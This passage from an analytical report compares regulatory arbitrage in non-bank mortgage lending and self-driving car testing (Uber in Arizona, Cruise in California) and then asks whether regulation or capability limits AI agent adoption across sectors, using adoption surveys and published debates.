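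Non-banks also collect payments on loans they have sold to investors. If homeowners stop paying, the non-bank may have to pay those investors from its own funds until the problem is resolved. Kim, Laufer and colleagues (2018) found in *Liquidity Crises in the Mortgage Market* that the sector had minimal resources to cover such a period. The same weakness led many non-banks to fail in the previous crisis and harmed consumers.

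Much of the remaining risk falls on taxpayers. By 2015 nearly 80% of fintech loans had some form of government guarantee. Stanford's *Regulation of the Mortgage Market Must Consider Shadow Banks* notes that moving loans into the market served by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac adds to the credit risk of those two companies, which the government had to rescue in 2008. Yet no federal agency generally supervises the financial soundness of non-banks. States do, but by October 2025 only 15 had adopted the model standards for non-banks or comparable ones.

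The shift may still have made the system safer in one respect. Buchak and colleagues note that non-banks do not fund themselves with government-insured deposits, so a wave of bad mortgages at a non-bank does not directly threaten people's savings. No study has yet established whether this benefit outweighs the risks from short-term credit and government guarantees.

Non-banks have kept most of what they gained. S&P Global's *Top mortgage lenders post big gains in 2025 as originations grow* (2026) puts their share of lending at 59.2% in 2025, down from 59.7% in 2024. That figure comes from the same federal records that Buchak and colleagues used, so it is the best one to compare with their 50% for 2015. Other counts are higher. Ivey's *Large Lenders, Nonbanks Increase Market Share in 1Q* (2025) gives 66.4% for early 2025, and GAO found 76% in 2024 among loans in federally backed securities.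 HousingWire reports a trade association's figure of 84.1%, which probably also leaves out many of the loans that banks keep.

### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without the testing permit that California required. The permit cost $150 and required companies to report crashes and any time a human had to take over. Uber argued that it did not need one because its cars were not autonomous under state law, since a person sat behind the wheel and monitored them. Within about a week, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber trucked them to Arizona.

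Arizona required almost nothing of companies testing automated cars. A 2015 order by its governor allowed tests as long as someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. The order included no instruction for the transport department to require applications. Uber obtained a California permit after all in March 2017 but kept a large operation in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. By March 2018 it had 40 test cars and 254 operators there.

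On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

1. The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.
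2. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact.
3. The software recognised an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid it within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard merely to soften a crash, and to rely on the operator instead.
4. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

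Uber had removed several protections. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, but Uber had set them to switch off when its software was driving. Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it put more cars on the road.

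Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera pointed at each one, but it rarely checked the recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The company had no safety division and no manager responsible only for safety.

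### How much Arizona's light rules mattered

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were, in order, Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's actions, and Arizona's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing." This order seems right because each of Uber's main failings could also have occurred under stricter rules.

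California's permit would probably not have prevented the crash. According to the NTSB, the state required companies to test in controlled conditions first, use trained operators who actively monitored the car, and report crashes and takeovers. Uber's operators had three weeks of training with written and driving tests, so the company could have met the training requirement. The NTSB's summary of California's conditions does not mention a second operator or checks of the recordings. The crash and takeover reports might have shown the public how often Uber's software failed, but the state would still have needed to act on them.

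A more thorough application might have made a difference. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require a plan for managing inattentive operators and have experts review it before granting a permit. A reviewer who asked Uber how often it checked its recordings would have found the weakness quickly. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, had no guidance for such tests before the crash. After the crash, it introduced a voluntary permit that required a second operator or enhanced training at speeds above 25 miles an hour. Pennsylvania approved none of the first six applications immediately and required more information from every applicant, which suggests that the reviewers read the applications.

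Federal rules left the same gap. Disabling Volvo's automatic braking system broke no federal standard, because none required cars to have such a system. The national road safety agency invited companies to describe their safety measures but did not require them to. When the NTSB wrote its findings, 16 companies had done so, while 62 had California permits.

Uber's move therefore clearly changed where the danger fell, but less clearly how great it was. The same software and single operator could have killed someone in San Francisco. Arizona's rules contributed because nobody outside Uber had to examine its precautions, and the people of Tempe bore the risk of a test that California had stopped on its own streets.

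### What California's permit did in the Cruise case

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

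The permit did not prevent this. The DMV had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a crash with a fire truck, according to InsideEVs. The DMV shared responsibility for the taxis with the California Public Utilities Commission. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the San Francisco City Attorney complained that the city had asked the commission to set safety requirements before letting the service expand. Even a thorough review might have missed the problem unless it tested what the car did when someone was trapped beneath it after a collision.

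The permit requirement gave the DMV a way to act after the crash. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) describes a meeting the next day at which Cruise showed officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped. Officials learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise said it had shared the material proactively. On 24 October the DMV suspended the permits on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could return only after showing that it had corrected the deficiencies. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) adds that such a suspension has no set time limit.

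Arizona also stopped Uber without a permit system. Its governor suspended the company's tests eight days after the Tempe crash, while California took 22 days to suspend Cruise. But Uber had already stopped its tests the day after the crash, and Arizona left its requirements for other companies unchanged. California's permit gave officials a legal basis for punishing an incomplete account and put the burden of proof on the company. Cruise halted its service across the country instead of moving its taxis to a more lenient state, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

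### The rules in three states

Arizona put its terms for driverless cars into statute in 2021. Texas was more lenient in 2017, when it allowed driverless cars and barred cities from regulating them, but in 2025 Senate Bill 2807 added a state authorization requirement for commercial services.

| | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with a person at the wheel | Permit | No special permit | No special permit |
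| Commercial service without a driver | DMV deployment permit, plus permission from the utilities commission to carry passengers | Written statement to the state | State authorization, required since 2026 |
| What the company provides | Evidence of earlier testing, and continuing reports | A statement that the car meets federal standards or has an exemption, can stop safely if its system fails, and has registration and insurance | A similar statement, and a plan for police and firefighters |
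| Main check before launch | Officials review the application and can ask for more | The company vouches for itself | Officials check that the company has made the required statements |

Like California, Texas can now suspend or withdraw an authorization if a service endangers the public, but it still does not examine the driving software in depth before granting one. If the Cruise case is typical, the power to stop a service may matter more than the initial review, as long as officials learn quickly what happened.

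### Crash rates of driverless taxis

Insurance claims provide a partly independent measure of safety. In 2024 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, and the reinsurance company Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the about 26 expected for human drivers over that distance. It had 88% fewer property damage claims.

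Claims are a good measure because an injured person has a reason to file one whatever the company reports. But Waymo co-wrote the study and supplied the mileage. A 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, so outsiders can count crashes more easily than they can calculate crash rates. The result also applies only to Waymo, since Cruise's cars ran on some of the same streets with different software.

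These miles are too few to show anything about deaths. At the Federal Aviation Administration's rate of 11.3 road deaths per billion miles, human drivers would cause about 0.3 deaths in 25.3 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 265 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than human drivers'.

If the injury figures are accurate, a state that delays a service like Waymo's leaves its residents with human drivers, who are more dangerous. But in 2018, Arizona's lenient rules exposed people to unfinished software. A lenient state therefore attracts both good and bad systems, and requiring a permit improves safety only if reviewers can tell them apart.

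### What made it easy to move

The stricter rules pushed activity elsewhere when there was a close substitute. A borrower could get almost the same mortgage at almost the same rate from a non-bank. A later paper by Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, once titled *The Limits of Shadow Banks*, shows that non-banks took over lending where they could easily sell the loans, but not where a lender had to keep them. Mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, for example, stayed mostly with banks, which have deposits to fund them. Uber also had a good substitute for San Francisco, since it could collect test data on the streets of Tempe.

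Companies must also be able to move to the lighter rules. Uber took its driverless cars to another state. Mortgage companies could operate under lighter rules by not taking deposits, and some lenders changed regulators without changing their business. Before the crisis, Countrywide, a huge lender that later collapsed, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, and critics called this evidence of a "competition in laxity" between agencies.

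Finally, an activity that depends on customers can move to lighter rules only if they can follow it. Home buyers could apply to a non-bank online, and investors bought the loans because of federal guarantees. Test cars need no customers, and Uber had stopped carrying passengers in them four months before the crash. A taxi service, however, needs riders in a particular city. A company that wants to serve San Francisco has to accept California's terms or give up the market, so strict rules may delay a taxi service without sending it elsewhere.

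Many AI agents resemble online lenders more than taxis, because a company can sell the same software from anywhere. But customers often still need something that a regulator controls. If an unauthorized agent renews a patient's prescription, the patient still needs a pharmacist to accept it, just as a non-bank needs a government guarantee to sell most of its loans. A rule about what qualifies for that acceptance or guarantee covers everyone who needs it, whatever their legal category. The federal government eventually set such a rule for mortgages. In 2022 Ginnie Mae, the government corporation that guarantees securities backed by FHA loans, tightened its financial requirements for issuers and included a capital ratio for non-banks.

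## Is regulation what holds agents back? Adoption compared across sectors and tasks

Stricter rules moved mortgages and test cars to companies and places with lighter rules, but this does not show that rules explain why AI agents are common in some kinds of work and rare in others. Programmers use agents heavily and don't need approval to do so, while hospitals need a lot of approval and use few agents, but software and medicine also differ in many other ways.

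### Where agents do their work

The best public data on agents come from one company, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through its models. A tool call is one action, such as running a program or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for a few percent at most.

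Counting actions exaggerates software's lead. Suppose a coding agent takes 40 actions to fix a bug and an office agent takes 4 to answer a customer. If both do the same number of jobs, the coding agent accounts for 91% of the actions. The sample also leaves out agents built on other companies' models and includes some tests that look like real work.

Anthropic counts any AI system that can act through tools as an agent, even if a person approves each step. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls. The true share could be lower, because the model that classified the calls sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, or higher, because customers may check the results later. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, so companies were apparently giving agents mostly work that they could undo.

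Even programmers hand over control gradually, though no regulator requires them to be cautious. New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they had partly replaced approving each action with watching the agent work. Some of the difference may come from distrustful users giving up early.

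Anthropic concludes that requiring human approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it would benefit if there were no such rule. Its evidence comes from programming, where a user can often see a mistake and stop it. The researchers acknowledge that people may keep approving each step for longer in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

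### What business surveys count

Official surveys cover the whole economy but measure the use of any kind of AI, not just agents. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the share of businesses that, as of 3 May 2026, had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks.

| Sector | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Information, which includes software publishers | 39.7% |
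| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| All sectors | 19.8% |
| Retail | About 14% |

Banks and insurers use AI more than twice as often as shops, whereas we would expect them to use it less if regulation were the main constraint. In the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), workers in finance and professional services report the highest use of generative AI at work. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that agriculture, transport and construction lag behind nationally. The amount of work that people do with text and figures on a computer seems to predict AI use better than how heavily their sector is regulated.

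However, these surveys would barely show how a sector's rules affect agents. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses and found that firms with AI used it most often for sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and information technology (41%). Two thirds of the firms with AI used it only to help people with their tasks. A bank that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one whose software approves loans, although lending rules affect only the second. Finance could therefore rank near the top for AI adoption even if those rules kept agents out of lending entirely.

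The survey also misses some users. It excludes farms and businesses without employees, and only about 10% of the businesses contacted responded. Managers may not know whether their staff use AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms said they used it in a business function. That 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because small firms dominate the unweighted count.

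Changes in survey wording also complicate comparisons over time. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) notes that only 10% of businesses reported using AI in October 2025, when the Census Bureau still asked about its use in "the production of goods and services". The bureau broadened the question the next month, and from December the figure was at least 17%. Most of that increase probably came from the new wording.

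Surveys of individuals give much higher figures. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work* (2026), 74% of the American public employees who responded used some form of AI, even though government offices work under many rules. The online sample was not representative, so the true share may be lower. Using AI can also mean only asking a chatbot to shorten a letter, which leaves decisions with the employee.

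### Why software came first

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), compares adoption in coding and medicine. AI coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Medical AI that matches human diagnostic accuracy in research often takes another three to five years to come into wide use. The report attributes this lag to regulatory approval, fitting the system into clinical work, and training doctors, but does not estimate how much of the lag is due to each.

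Software would probably have adopted agents first even if all sectors were regulated alike. A programmer can run the code, see within minutes whether it works, and restore yesterday's version if it doesn't. A doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a new dose was right, and can't undo it once the patient has taken it. Software work is also in digital form already, and the people who build agents are programmers, so they know what to build.

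The example below uses invented figures, in minutes per task, to show how these differences combine with rules. An employer gains from an agent if it saves more time than is spent checking its work, dealing with the errors that slip through, and complying with the rules.

| | Fixing code | Medical task that is fairly easy to check | Medical task that is hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 30 | 30 | 30 |
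| Checking | 5 | 15 | 28 |
| Average cost of missed errors | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Net gain without rules | 24 | 5 | −8 |
| Compliance | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Net gain with rules | 24 | −3 | −16 |

Regulation is the rate limiter for the easier medical task, because the hospital would use the agent if the rule were repealed, but compliance accounts for only 8 of the 27 minutes that separate this task from fixing code. For the harder task, the hospital would not use the agent even without the rule. We cannot tell which case applies just from the fact that programmers use agents and hospitals do not.

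Rules can also change the other rows, because certification can reduce checking and strict liability makes a missed error more expensive. *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors* (Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma, 2026) reviews 45 studies and identifies heavy compliance burdens on small and medium-sized firms as one of three main obstacles. The review sorts the literature by theme, so it shows that researchers often report this burden but does not estimate how many firms would have adopted AI without it.

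### Note-taking and diagnosis in the same clinic

Comparing two products within medicine removes some of these differences. Many American doctors now use AI that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. This software mostly falls outside FDA device review as long as it only records what was said and the doctor checks the draft. Autonomous retinal tests such as IDx-DR need FDA authorization.

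AI note-taking has spread much further than automated retinal testing. The Permanente Medical Group, a large physicians' group in California, reported in the journal *NEJM Catalyst* in 2025 that its doctors had used AI note-taking more than 2.5 million times in about a year. Insurance claims show roughly 6,000 automated retinal tests a year nationwide.

Those totals are not directly comparable, because a doctor can use note-taking at almost every visit but a diabetic patient needs the eye test only about once a year. Americans make around a billion visits to doctors' offices annually, so this one group's use covered about 0.2% of visits nationwide. The retinal tests covered about 0.02% of the eye tests diabetic patients need each year. Even if the claims data missed nine out of ten tests, the eye test's national share would only equal the share that one medical group reached with note-taking.

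Device review is one of several differences between the products:

| | AI note-taking | Autonomous retinal diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review before sale | Mostly not needed | Needed |
| Payment | The clinic pays from its own budget | Medicare pays about $45 a test |
| Equipment | A phone or computer | A special camera |
| Effect on the clinic's workload | Replaces typing | Adds a test to the visit |
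| Who can notice a mistake | The doctor, who heard the conversation | Usually nobody in the clinic |
| Who is responsible for a mistake | Mainly the doctor who signs the note | Less clear, since no doctor makes the diagnosis |

Note-taking software spread without a billing code of its own, even though the eye test has one. Clinics evidently buy software that removes work their doctors dislike, even if no insurer pays for it. The eye test gives the clinic extra work, but much of the benefit goes to patients who keep their sight and insurers who avoid later costs. Hospitals had the same reason to delay buying electronic records before the federal subsidies.

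Device review cannot explain the low use of IDx-DR after its authorization, but it may explain why clinics have few similar products to choose from. A note-taking company can sell one product to every specialty, while the maker of a diagnostic system needs evidence for each disease. Clinics might buy IDx-DR more readily if it could also check for several other conditions.

Note-taking software, like IDx-DR, is not an autonomous agent, because the note waits for a doctor's signature. A better comparison would keep the task similar and change only the rule. The FDA made one possible in January 2026, when it relaxed enforcement for software that gives doctors a single recommendation but not for software that analyses medical images. Researchers could compare hospitals' purchases of both kinds before and after that date, as others did with hospitals inside and outside the electronic records subsidy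 programme. If purchases of single-recommendation software rose much faster, that would suggest the rule had been holding it back.

### The argument that caution is justified

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical work largely because people have good reason to be careful. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates three stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people change how they work to use them. Rapid progress in the first stage does not make the other two equally fast.

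Narayanan and Kapoor's main medical example is the Epic Sepsis Model. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The model looked accurate on old records because this input partly revealed the diagnosis, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that nobody can foresee every such fault in a complex system, so developers have to learn from real use on a small scale. The program AlphaZero could teach itself chess by playing against itself for a few hours at no risk to anyone, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve because their mistakes could kill people.

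On this view, regulation often enforces limits that safety concerns would impose anyway. If so, repealing a rule would speed adoption less than its critics expect, because a sensible hospital would still test the software. But the essay's evidence is mostly indirect. Narayanan and Kapoor had found about 50 uses of algorithms to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is one possible reason, but simple methods may also be cheaper or predict about as well. They call for more research on why use lags behind invention, and take seriously the worry that rules on high-risk AI are already too onerous.

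In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position so that it is less of a defence of existing rules. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They criticise both those who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and those who treat current professions and procedures as fixed. Their example of the latter is resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

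Clinical trials, for example, will still take years even if AI designs new drugs faster. Defenders of the status quo tend to end their argument there, while Kapoor and colleagues would also ask which parts of drug testing could be faster without losing what makes it useful.

### Whether capability or competition will overcome the limits

The strongest reply comes from the AI Futures Project, which expects very fast progress. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most conservative users, such as hospital committees buying sepsis software, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. Doctors can ask a general chatbot on their phones to check a treatment plan without going through a committee, and the post cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

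That figure is hard to reconcile with the Wolters Kluwer survey, in which 17% of American hospital staff had used an unapproved AI tool. The surveys asked different people different questions, and some employers approve chatbots. But the general point still holds, because patients' use of chatbots has also grown without a regulator acting first.

The reply is less convincing about agents. A doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion still makes the decision, but an agent that renews prescriptions, like Doctronic's, needs the state and pharmacists to accept its renewals. So competition can spread AI advice outside a compliance regime more easily than AI actions that the regime has to recognise.

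The AI Futures Project's first answer to this is that AI companies face few rules themselves and can immediately use their best models to build better ones, until the models are capable enough to help remove other bottlenecks, including bureaucratic ones. This answer depends on a forecast about AI research, which current adoption figures from hospitals cannot refute. *AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection, that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and not about the technology. But anyone asking what limits agents now needs evidence about institutions.

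The second answer is that governments will be eager users. Medicare's prior authorization trial launched quickly, which supports this and suggests that rules quickly stop being an obstacle when the authority that controls payment wants the software.

The two camps disagree less about the near future than their titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), authors from both sides agreed that until AI could do virtually everything top humans can, industries would hand over tasks gradually, as they became convinced it was reliable. They also agreed that the AI systems of the time should not control critical systems by themselves. They differed on how soon AI would reach that level and whether real-world feedback would slow its development.

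Anthropic's count of tool calls could help show whether capability or institutions limit the use of agents if the company repeated it every year, published the share for each regulated task, and adjusted for the number of calls per job. If agents spread in medicine and law whenever models improved, even where rules and payments stayed the same, capability would have been the rate limiter. If their use rose mainly after a state changed a licensing rule or an insurer began to pay, institutions would have been holding them back.
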